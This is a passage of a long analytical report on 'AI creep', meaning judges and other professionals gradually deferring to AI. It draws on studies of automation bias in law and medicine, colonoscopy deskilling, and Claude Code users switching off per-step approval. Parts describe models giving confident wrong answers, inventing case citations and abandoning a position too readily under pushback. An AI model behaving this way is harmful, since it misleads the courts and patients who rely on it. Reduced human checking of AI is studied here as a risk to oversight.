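The test conditions may also have encouraged checking. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys, and they knew their job was to look for defects. But experienced staff might be better at spotting the AI's errors than students who had learned the task that day.

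### Other tests of legal text

The Los Angeles study also describes earlier experiments that measured speed and quality. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students legal drafting assignments and found that GPT-4 saved them a lot of time but changed the quality of their work little, if at all. Nielsen, Skylaki, Norkute and Stremitzer had 206 law students work with legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. When AI highlighted important passages, the students took 30% less time with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

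One possible reason is that the students with summaries read the complaints anyway. That would be reassuring about deference, but a summary used that way would not save time for a judge with a full caseload. Judges who keep using summaries may be those who have stopped reading the originals. Highlighting seems safer because the reader still has the whole document in front of her, although she may skim the passages the AI did not mark.

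Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that research on legal AI has measured how often particular tools fail but not how likely users are to catch the failures. The Los Angeles study is a partial exception because it compares people's answers with the AI's mistakes. Williams adds that the likelihood of catching an error depends on its type, since checking the output can expose an invented citation but not a missing case or fact.

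Planting errors is a good way to study deference to AI, because the researcher knows exactly what a reviewer should find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in the citations of legal briefs, but they tested whether AI systems, not people, would catch them. According to Williams, the system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but most of its alarms were false. The systems detected invented cases easily but had more trouble with real cases that the brief had misrepresented.

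*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) draws on interviews with American public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Some said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than false citations. One found that the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited real cases for principles the cases did not support, which the lawyer knew from having read them. The interviews cannot show how many such errors lawyers miss, since people can only describe the ones they noticed.

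A reader also cannot rely on the AI to sound unsure when it is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law and counted the answers that were wrong but highly confident. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, whose average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Meta AI often applied rules from before a change in the law, and a lawyer who knew only the old rule might take such an answer as confirmation.

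Williams describes a study by Salinas and colleagues in which law professors generally preferred answers written by AI to answers written by other law professors. The professors judged which answer would be better for students, and the study did not measure whether the answers were correct. Still, it suggests that lawyers cannot always rely on poor writing as a sign that they should check AI text more carefully.

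None of these experiments gave a judge a well-written summary with one important fact missing. Researchers could test this with the café case by giving some judges a summary that includes the cancelled order and others a summary that omits it. Both groups would have access to all nine statements. The researchers could then record how many judges opened the statements and how many changed their view of the roofer. This would be much closer to the situation that worries Dame Victoria Sharp than a test with invented citations.

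### What judges say they would delegate

Judges' views suggest where they would at least try to limit their use of AI. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three one-hour focus groups held in 2025 with 12 British judges. Five were justices of the UK Supreme Court, one sat in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the County Court.

The judges saw the final evaluation of a case as human work, some because they doubted that a system based on prediction reasons in the way a judgment requires, and others because they thought people who lose a case accept the result more easily if a person has listened to them. They were most reluctant to involve AI in decisions about prison or taking children into care, and more open to letting it settle a £500 dispute over a used car.

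The judges' views on other tasks depended on their court. Trial judges saw finding the facts as the main part of their job and would not leave it to AI, because it can depend on who is telling the truth. Appeal judges usually take the facts as the trial judge found them, and some were happy to have AI set them out. The Supreme Court justices wanted to keep writing their own judgments, but the groups thought AI drafting might make sense in busier courts.

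Some of the suggestions went further than these principles imply. One judge was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by reading the paperwork and offering "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is". Another wanted AI to write the three-quarters of a judgment that covers the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision. Both judges would still decide the case, but after reading the AI's answer or its account of the arguments. A judge could therefore sincerely promise never to delegate a decision and still work much like the café judge.

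Part of the judges' caution came from bad experiences with the tools. Several had received plausible but wrong answers about cases they knew well. One had tried Microsoft's Copilot on a group of documents and would not trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar. This kind of caution may fade as the tools improve, but an objection to machines deciding whether a child stays with their family would not.

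The judges also anticipated some of the dangers. One worried that people would come to rely on AI's account of the source documents and "never go into" them, and so lose the chance of finding something that did not fit. But the judges were talking among colleagues about tools that many of them had barely used. Their comments are evidence of what they think is proper, and a poor guide to what they would do with a reliable tool and a backlog of work.

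### Following the same people over time

None of these studies of text-producing AI followed the same judges or lawyers over months, as a test of AI creep would have to. The Virginia study of risk scores covered a longer period and found that their influence declined. The Wisconsin trial assigned printouts for about 30 months, so comparing its early and late cases could show whether judges came to agree with the tool more often. But a risk score performs only one task, so although judges' trust in it can grow or shrink, they cannot gradually move from asking it to list the issues to asking it to draft the ruling.

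Some of the British judges liked the idea of a randomised trial that would give half the judges AI assistance and compare appeal rates between the two groups. Others objected that gathering enough data might take 500 years. Appeals would also be a poor measure of creep, because a party probably wouldn't know that the judge had relied too heavily on AI, and would have little reason to appeal on that ground if the ruling was accurate.

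The Los Angeles researchers are planning a year-long study with the court. They acknowledge that staff could come to rely on the tool too much or too little after weeks or months of use. The study could record whether staff open the cited pages less often over the year, which would be direct evidence of complacency. It would be less likely to detect reliance spreading to the merits of cases, because the tool answers a fixed list of questions. To detect that, the researchers would also have to record what else staff and judges had started asking AI to do.

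## What has happened in medicine and other professions?

Doctors sometimes follow wrong advice from a language model, even after training in how to use one. Whether their own skills fade is less certain, because a Polish study found that unaided performance fell and a Norwegian one did not. In software, as people gain experience, they approve an AI agent's actions one by one less often but interrupt it more. These professions are a useful comparison because more of their work has right and wrong answers than a judge's does, so researchers can measure the effects of relying on AI.

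### Doctors given faulty advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, May 2025) describes a planned trial to measure how far doctors defer to ChatGPT when it is wrong. They ran the trial in Pakistan that summer, and the results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically.

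Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

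Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the second group's six recommendations were faulty, so if the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

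The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the doctors did with faulty recommendations than they would have done alone. The faulty recommendations may have misled some doctors, but those doctors also went without the help that good recommendations would have given. Even a doctor who spotted every error could therefore have scored lower than one who received sound advice. The gap between the groups does show that the quality of the advice matters a great deal.

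A newer model than GPT-4o would make fewer mistakes, but that matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors scored higher when they also saw ratings of the advice's likely accuracy, which suggests that those without the ratings were still accepting some of the errors.

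A study of skin specialists comes closer to separating the harm from the lost help, because the doctors had to answer before they saw any advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, and after each one saw an AI assistant's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

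Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
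| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

The second row is the clearest evidence here of people deferring to wrong advice, since these doctors had already reached the right answer by themselves. Doctors gave up a right answer 17 times when the AI was wrong, but they failed to adopt the AI's right answer 61 times when they were wrong, so in this test they missed more correct answers by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much.

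Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so they could not show that the citations caused the changes of mind. A doctor who was already persuaded by the AI's answer might have judged the same passage more favourably. The number of cases in which the AI misled a doctor is also small. Still, the result is a warning against treating citations as a foolproof safeguard. In the café case, suppose the chronology's entry for 1 March had linked to the apprentice's statement. The judge could have clicked on the genuine link, read "around the start of March", and taken that as confirmation of a date the tool had invented.

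Other medical evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, describes a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of the people reading the scans (Dratsch et al., 2023). But it also describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access could have scored much higher by deferring to the model more often.

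Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before appointments with specialists. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying which of the doctors' notes came from consultations with the chatbot's help. The notes did not differ detectably in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans either.

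The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against subtler influence, because they compared groups of notes and did not plant errors to see who would catch them. A doctor who never asked about a symptom because the chatbot had not mentioned it would still have written an ordinary note.

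### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Hospitals use it to measure quality because doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

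At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. After that, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors performed some examinations with AI and some without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this to look at how the doctors did on the days without it.

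The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations after each centre introduced the AI, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

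The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. The researchers suggest in their paper that doctors may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without the tool. They did not measure any of these, and had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

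Other explanations are possible because the study was observational and compared two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors might miss more growths whether or not they had used AI, and the extra patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

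Chance may have contributed too. One centre's detection rate fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%, while the rates at the two centres that started lowest fell much less. If the 39.7% was unusually high by luck, the rate would probably have dropped anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think that using AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work and that the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already reduced. But the three rates would also fit a general fall in detection, caused by workload or a different mix of patients, with AI giving its usual modest boost, and the study cannot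 show which explanation is right.

The practical harm is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is somewhat reassuring because these are the more dangerous growths, but they were too rare in the study to rule out a change.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the study would be evidence of deskilling or complacency, not of AI creep, because the system did the same job throughout.

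### Does the loss last?

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

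The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, as estimated by the doctor, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas. The levels are therefore not comparable between countries, but the changes within each row are informative:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, but using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not studied |
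| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not studied | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not studied | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work was tested, they were still using AI on other days. Any deskilling might therefore disappear once the doctors stop using the tool. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

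If the loss is temporary, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened in Poland. A doctor who is used to AI drawing a box around each growth may watch the screen less actively on days without it. She could recover from such a lapse of attention much faster than from a loss of knowledge, but it would still matter to her patients on those days.

The Norwegian result does not rule out harm from AI. A rough conversion of the study's statistical range suggests that the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen by up to about five percentage points without being noticed. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

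The less experienced doctors' final phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so they may also have improved through ordinary practice, which could have masked a loss. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. As a group, they also saw a somewhat different mix of patients by then, including fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, which tended to go with lower detection rates in this study.

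Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others that also found no decline in unaided detection after doctors began using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding growths kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal, but the study has the same problem, because doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

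Together, the colonoscopy studies make a short-term drop in unaided performance plausible and a permanent one doubtful. But they concern a visual skill, which is different from working out whether to believe a witness. A judge who stops practising that skill might lose it faster, more slowly or not at all.

### Programmers who stop approving every step

The closest thing to a large-scale record of people loosening their supervision of AI comes from programming. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs computer code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to let it act without checking with them, which is called auto-approval.

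*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through other software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people trust its products, but it also has usage records that outside researchers do not.

New users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News' account of the study. By the time they reached 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. They also interrupted the agent more often as they gained that experience, in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%.

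Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and instead interrupt the agent when it goes in the wrong direction. On that reading, they still oversee the agent, but in a different way. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because she can prevent a mistake by saying no.

The rise in interruptions suggests that people don't simply stop paying attention, but it doesn't show that they supervise as well as before. Somebody might interrupt because she has thought of a better idea, or because she has given the agent a harder job that needs more guidance. And she can interrupt only if she notices something wrong while the agent is working, whereas the approval prompt makes her stop whether she has noticed anything or not. Interruptions nearly doubled, from five turns in a hundred to nine, but the other 91 still had none. The Decoder's *AI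 agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took a more sceptical view of the same data, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

In the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Like AI creep, the shift was gradual, and Anthropic thinks it suggests "a steady accumulation of trust".

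The resemblance is imperfect, because a gradual rise in an average does not mean that each person changed gradually. A programmer might use Claude Code for a month, decide that the prompts are a nuisance, and turn them off. If thousands of people do that at different times, the average rises steadily even though each of them made one deliberate choice. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. People who are uncomfortable with giving the agent freedom may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remain.

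Auto-approval also measures how closely people watch the agent, not what they ask it to do. To find AI creep in software, researchers would have to know whether the same programmers first asked for small corrections and later let the agent decide how to design the program. Programmers have had plenty of opportunity to make that change. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, far longer than anyone spends with a chatbot in a laboratory experiment.

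### How mistakes come to light

Programmers have a good reason to check less, because many mistakes show up anyway. If an agent breaks a program, the program may soon crash, fail an automatic test or prompt a customer to complain. A user who has turned off the approval prompts can learn from this and turn them on again. Some errors stay hidden, such as a security flaw that nobody has yet exploited, but a programmer gets far more evidence about how reliable the agent is than a judge gets about an AI summary.

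Doctors wait longer to learn of their mistakes, and may never learn of them, because a missed adenoma can take years to become a cancer and many never do. A doctor would also be unlikely to notice her own decline. On average, the Polish doctors each performed about 34 examinations without AI in the three months after it arrived. At the old detection rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients, and at the new rate in between seven and eight. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The decline became visible only when the researchers combined the results of 19 doctors.

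Medicine can at least check such results, because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma and a hospital can follow its patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. The researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the first screening missed. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard screening. AI support also cut the work of reading scans by about 44%. If the radiologists had begun to miss dangerous cancers because they trusted the AI too much, more of these cancers would probably have appeared in the AI group.

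A court has no similar test for whether a judge weighed the evidence wrongly. Suppose the café owner loses her £38,000 claim because the judge wrongly believed that the owner had asked for a cheaper roof the day before the roofer sent his revised quotation. A forgotten email might turn up and show when the conversation took place, but most likely nothing would reveal the mistake the way a tumour or a program crash can. The owner would pay for a new kitchen and the judge would start her next case. An appeal would be unlikely to help, because the mistake is one of fact.

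Combining many cases would help courts less than it helps medicine. If a court ran the randomised trial that some British judges favoured, and the judges with AI ruled for defendants more often than the others, it would know that AI had influenced decisions but not which group had decided more cases correctly. Deskilling would be just as hard to detect, because a court has no agreed measure of how well its judges weigh evidence without AI, whereas a hospital can measure how many adenomas its doctors find without it.

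## Is relying on AI different from relying on a law clerk?

Relying on AI is more like relying on a law clerk than critics of AI tend to assume. Better tools could remove several of the differences, but two are likely to last. First, many courts may end up using the same few models. Second, the public has had decades to get used to clerks drafting rulings, whereas with AI creep, a tool would be drafting them before most litigants knew.

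### The case for the comparison

In April 2026 Arthur Gilbert, a retired Californian appeal judge, included two paragraphs by ChatGPT in his newspaper column and told his readers only afterwards. The paragraphs imitated his style and warned against trusting AI. Gilbert (2026) conceded in *'The horror! The horror!'* that they were "not bad". Their quality alarmed him all the more because the Los Angeles trial court where he once sat was trying out Learned Hand, a tool that can draft tentative rulings.

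Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, answered a week later. McCormack (2026), in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, argued that every one of his objections applies equally to law clerks, who assist individual judges, and to staff attorneys, who work for a court as a whole. They draft memos and tentative rulings every day, and judges revise and sign them. American courts have worked this way for over a century, she wrote, and nobody calls it an abdication. (McCormack used to run the American Arbitration Association, which offers the AI arbitrator.)

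She also asked what happens to litigants without that help. Her examples include a single mother whose motion has waited 14 months for a ruling, and a defendant whose motion has waited two years because nobody had time to read it. She cites figures showing that 40% of judges report chronic fatigue and 30% meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. An AI draft may be worse than the work of a rested judge with enough time, but many litigants don't have such a judge available to them.

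An AI tool may also be more consistent than people. In a lecture reported in UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?*, law professor Eric Posner described giving human judges and AI models a hard problem about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error.

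McCormack overstates what Gilbert's experiment proved, since a good imitation of a newspaper column doesn't show that a tool can decide a motion. The comparison with law clerks also suits some courts better than others. Most trial judges in England have never had anyone to draft their rulings, so delegating that work to AI would be a new practice for them.

There is a larger gap in her main argument, that the judge remains the decision-maker. This holds only if the judge reads drafts critically, whoever wrote them, and in AI creep the judge has gradually stopped doing so. If the café judge had handed the same five steps to a clerk, her signature would have been just as misleading. The comparison shows that AI drafting need not be worse than clerk drafting, but it can't justify deferring to AI, because deferring to a clerk would be wrong too.

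### What a ruling is for

In *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the American law professor Orin Kerr responds to a suggestion by his colleague Daniel Solove that an AI model is "just a law clerk". Kerr thinks individual authorship matters in scholarship, where AI-written work reminds him of a saxophonist who plays a John Coltrane recording instead of a solo. He thinks it matters little in a ruling, which is an exercise of government power. A decision by three appeal judges binds later courts equally, whichever of them signs it.

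Kerr doesn't say whether his argument means judges may write with AI, though it removes one reason against it. But he also says that the names on a ruling are those of the people with power over its message. A judge who defers to a draft gives up some of that power, even though her name stays on the ruling.

Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, gives the court's reasons a larger role. The reasons often determine what an order means and what rule later courts must follow. Many people also think that a ruling has its full authority only if the court itself has offered an adequate justification, even if a party or a commentator could supply one. Yet Re points out that clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of American judicial opinions, which means the judge is endorsing a justification that somebody else wrote.

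Endorsing a draft seems good enough if the judge understands the reasons and would defend them, which she can do with text from AI. But she may lose the test that writing provides. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "will not write", meaning that they tried to set out their reasons, found that the reasons failed, and changed their minds. A clerk can run into the same problem and report it. To write the café ruling in the roofer's favour, a clerk would need to explain why the roofer cancelled half of his membrane order on 27 February, apparently before the owner had asked about a cheaper roof. A clerk who couldn't explain this would probably go back to the judge.

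Re expects this to happen less often with AI, because a tool can write a plausible opinion for almost any conclusion, even a weak one. But he notes that judges could have AI point out the problems in a draft. A tool that did this reliably would remove the difference, and it might flag problems more readily than a clerk who is nervous about contradicting her boss.

### Who is behind the draft

A judge can ask a clerk why a memo leaves out the cancelled order. The clerk may say that she thought it irrelevant, or admit that she never read the statement that mentioned it. A language model will also answer, but its answer is new text and may not describe how it produced the memo. Software could largely solve this by recording which pages the tool used, and that record would be more reliable than a clerk's memory.

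The model may also abandon a position too easily, as one did in Suttle and Lillis's trials when given an opposing argument. Re thinks friction with clerks helps judges deliberate, because clerks have their own views and new clerks keep arriving. A judge whose tool follows every instruction without objection has less reason to reconsider. Developers could train a tool to maintain its position, though a judge who found that tiresome could presumably switch it off.

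After a few months a judge knows which of her clerks is careless with dates. She may know much less about an AI tool, especially if the supplier changes it without telling her. But a new clerk is unfamiliar too, and what one judge learns about a clerk helps few others. Courts could test a single model on thousands of past cases and publish its weaknesses. An article in Lawfare describes a small step in that direction, in which a language model answered questions that judges had asked in a real appeal about TikTok. The aim was to help judges learn what AI does well and badly as an advocate. If courts repeated such tests after every update, judges might come to know their tool better than they know their clerks.

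Judges are responsible for their rulings whether they rely on a clerk or on AI. Nobody suggested holding the AI responsible for the order in either of two examples from Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In the first, the appeals court that took the Mississippi schools case away from Judge Wingate wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. In the second, a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that do not exist.

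A clerk bears some responsibility for her work because she can lose her job and her reputation, and she may care whether the litigant gets a fair result. A model has no career to lose, and its supplier works for the court, not the litigant. Better technology won't change that, though a law could make suppliers pay for errors. The difference seems modest, because a careless clerk can still write a worse draft than a good tool, even with her career at stake.

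### When every court uses the same drafter

Different clerks make different mistakes, so one clerk may catch what another missed. Courts that use the same model could lose some of that protection, even if the model is more accurate than the clerks. Suppose a trial judge's clerk overlooks a decisive fact in 10 of every 100 cases. Every case is appealed, and another clerk, working independently, overlooks the fact in one of those ten, so it remains overlooked in one case in 100.

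Suppose that both courts use an AI tool that overlooks such facts in only 5 cases in 100. If it overlooks the same facts on appeal, all five errors survive. In this example, the more accurate tool does worse overall whenever the appeal court would, without it, miss fewer than one in five of the trial court's errors.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Clerks often have similar training and read the same briefs, so their mistakes overlap too, and an appeal court can rely on the losing side to point out some of what the trial judge missed. Courts could reduce the overlap by using different models, but the research on essays suggests that different models tend to produce the same arguments. Better systems may therefore reduce this difference but not remove it.

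Karin Schwartz, a Californian judge, describes a danger she calls "discretion flattening" in *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026), which can arise even when the AI makes no errors. On many questions the law requires a judge to balance several factors but doesn't fix how much each one counts, so more than one answer is acceptable. An AI analysis might describe every factor correctly and recommend a reasonable result, yet make that result look like the only acceptable one. The judge may not notice that she has a choice, or she may know it and still start from the AI's answer.

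Schwartz considers the objection that a clerk's persuasive memo can also influence a judge. She replies that people tend to give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, and cites experiments from 2019. But research on algorithm aversion suggests the opposite. A better reply is that a persuasive clerk influences one judge at a time, while a model could influence every judge who uses it.

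Suppose the café owner wins part of her claim, and the judge must decide how much of her legal costs the roofer should pay. Fifty judges might choose anything from 40% to 90%. If they all started from an AI recommendation of 65%, most might settle between 60% and 70%, and none of those awards would be wrong. Litigants in similar cases would be treated more equally, which is a benefit and one of the aims of sentencing guidelines. But a public body writes those guidelines, and lawyers can read and criticise them, whereas 65% would become the norm for costs without anyone choosing it, and perhaps without anyone knowing.

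Uniformity could also slow the development of the common law, which judges build case by case. The column in Slaw argues that the common law grows because judges reason by different routes. It accepts that some convergence is good, and mentions a dissertation by the Canadian lawyer Jon Khan that argues for more standardised judgments. But it objects to convergence on whatever a model happens to produce because of its training data and its developers' preferences.

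One reader of the column suggested measuring the effect. Researchers could check whether judges are citing a smaller set of cases each year, and whether rulings in comparable cases have become more alike since AI drafting began. They would have to separate AI from other causes, because clerks and computers seem to have had a similar effect. Re notes that US Supreme Court opinions became longer and more alike, with more citations, once the justices had both clerks and computers.

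### Wrong decisions and broken promises

People who object to deference may mean that it produces wrong decisions, or that the litigant was entitled to a human decision and did not get one. The first objection loses its force if the tool is better than the judge. Suppose that each of 100 cases has two possible outcomes, and that the judge alone would get 80 right and the tool 90. Suppose also that they disagree in 20 cases, of which the tool is right in 15 and the judge in 5. If she always defers, she gets 90 right instead of the 80 she would get alone. If she relies on the tool appropriately, overriding it in only four cases, where she has seen something it missed, and is right in three of them, she gets 92.

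Something like this may already be true of narrow factual checks, as the Los Angeles test with law students suggested. It is harder to establish for the merits of a case, because people disagree about what would make a decision better. In another of Posner's experiments, which used a war crimes case, human judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the AI models ignored this and followed the law. Some would call that an improvement, but Posner compared the models to law students, who also tend to apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

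In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Nathalie Smuha argues that we need an ideal of good judging before we can say whether AI improves it. Her ideal includes some inherently human virtues as well as legal knowledge. The models' consistency is also disputed. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), Grimmelmann and two colleagues argue that experimental results from using language models to interpret legal texts are "brittle and arbitrary".

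The complaint about a broken promise would still apply if the tool never made mistakes. If the café judge mostly adopted the tool's assessment, the owner did not get the human decision they were promised, even if the assessment was right.

The owner's legal rights here are uncertain. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives her the right to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", but it does not mention humans. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That restriction would probably not cover the café judge, because she thought about the tool's answer and signed the ruling herself. McCormack doubts that litigants care who does the work, because they "only want their problems solved". Some would surely prefer a machine's decision this week to a judge's in two years, and that would be a good reason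 to offer them the choice.

### What Vos would require

Sir Geoffrey Vos is more enthusiastic about AI than most senior judges, but he also sets conditions. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) told a conference that AI is just a tool, like a chain saw, which is useful in the right hands and dangerous in the wrong ones. He said nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages. AI would take a couple of minutes to compare a claim with past awards, while the wait for a judge might be more like two years.

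In the same speech he gave three reasons for caution. A court is the last resort, so after an appeal nobody is likely to correct a wrong decision. Machines may never fully reproduce human empathy and insight. And an AI decision reflects the state of knowledge at one moment, so the law could stop developing if people lost the ability to check the machine's decisions. The parties to a case cannot waive that last concern, because it affects everyone who comes to court after them.

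By April 2026 Vos thought economics would inevitably lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions. He expected this to begin with the parties' consent, which they would soon give automatically because a machine is so much faster and cheaper. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, also thinks overburdened courts will find it hard to resist using AI to draft rulings.

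But Vos said people should give up a human decision only with "their fully informed consent", and only after a careful public debate and the necessary legislation. He also thinks human judges will still have to make the final decisions on appeal about a person's basic rights. His prediction is in some tension with the condition of informed consent, because agreement that has become automatic may not be well informed, and a party facing a two-year queue may agree only to avoid the wait.

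### Why drift troubles supporters too

Vos's conditions apply when a machine makes the decision. A judge who uses AI as a tool needs nobody's consent, and AI creep can take her from using the tool to leaving the decision to it without any event that would prompt a court to ask for consent. The café owner would have had no say at any of the five steps. Vos warns that if people don't understand why justice matters, inappropriate uses of AI may "pass unnoticed under the radar".

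Someone who wants AI to decide small claims has good reason to dislike creep. A parliament that set up an AI court openly could choose the types of case, test the tool on them and guarantee an appeal to a human judge. If the tool came into use through creep, it might weigh evidence in cases that nobody had chosen or tested it for, and an appeal court would not know to look for its influence. The café owner might also wait two years for a human judge and then receive much the same decision that a tool could have given her in minutes.

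A judge who expects ridicule has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, which makes informed consent less likely. The law professor Lawrence Lessig does not write with AI himself, but in *Against AI-shaming* (2026) he criticised people who shame those who do. In December 2026 he wrote a second post, subtitled "Welcome Judges!", about the rise of AI-written judicial opinions.

The history of law clerks complicates the argument from consent. Re cites a book by Artemus Ward and David Weiden, who found that US Supreme Court justices gradually went from doing the work themselves to delegating it to their clerks. Litigants did not consent to that either, and most people now accept it. Supporters of AI drafting could argue that people will come to accept it too.

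Re suggests that the public can respect a ruling written with clerks because clerks are experts with a special position. But people may respect a ruling less if they know that AI wrote it and that their own chatbot could write an equally impressive one for the other side. He thinks some courts may give up AI writing tools to protect the authority that comes from human authorship. Vos expects younger people to be less attached to human judges, and thinks they don't share their elders' hostility to quicker, cheaper decisions by machines. If he is right, many of them would agree to an AI decision if a court asked, which makes it harder to excuse a court that doesn't ask.

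## Where do court rules draw the line between help and decision?

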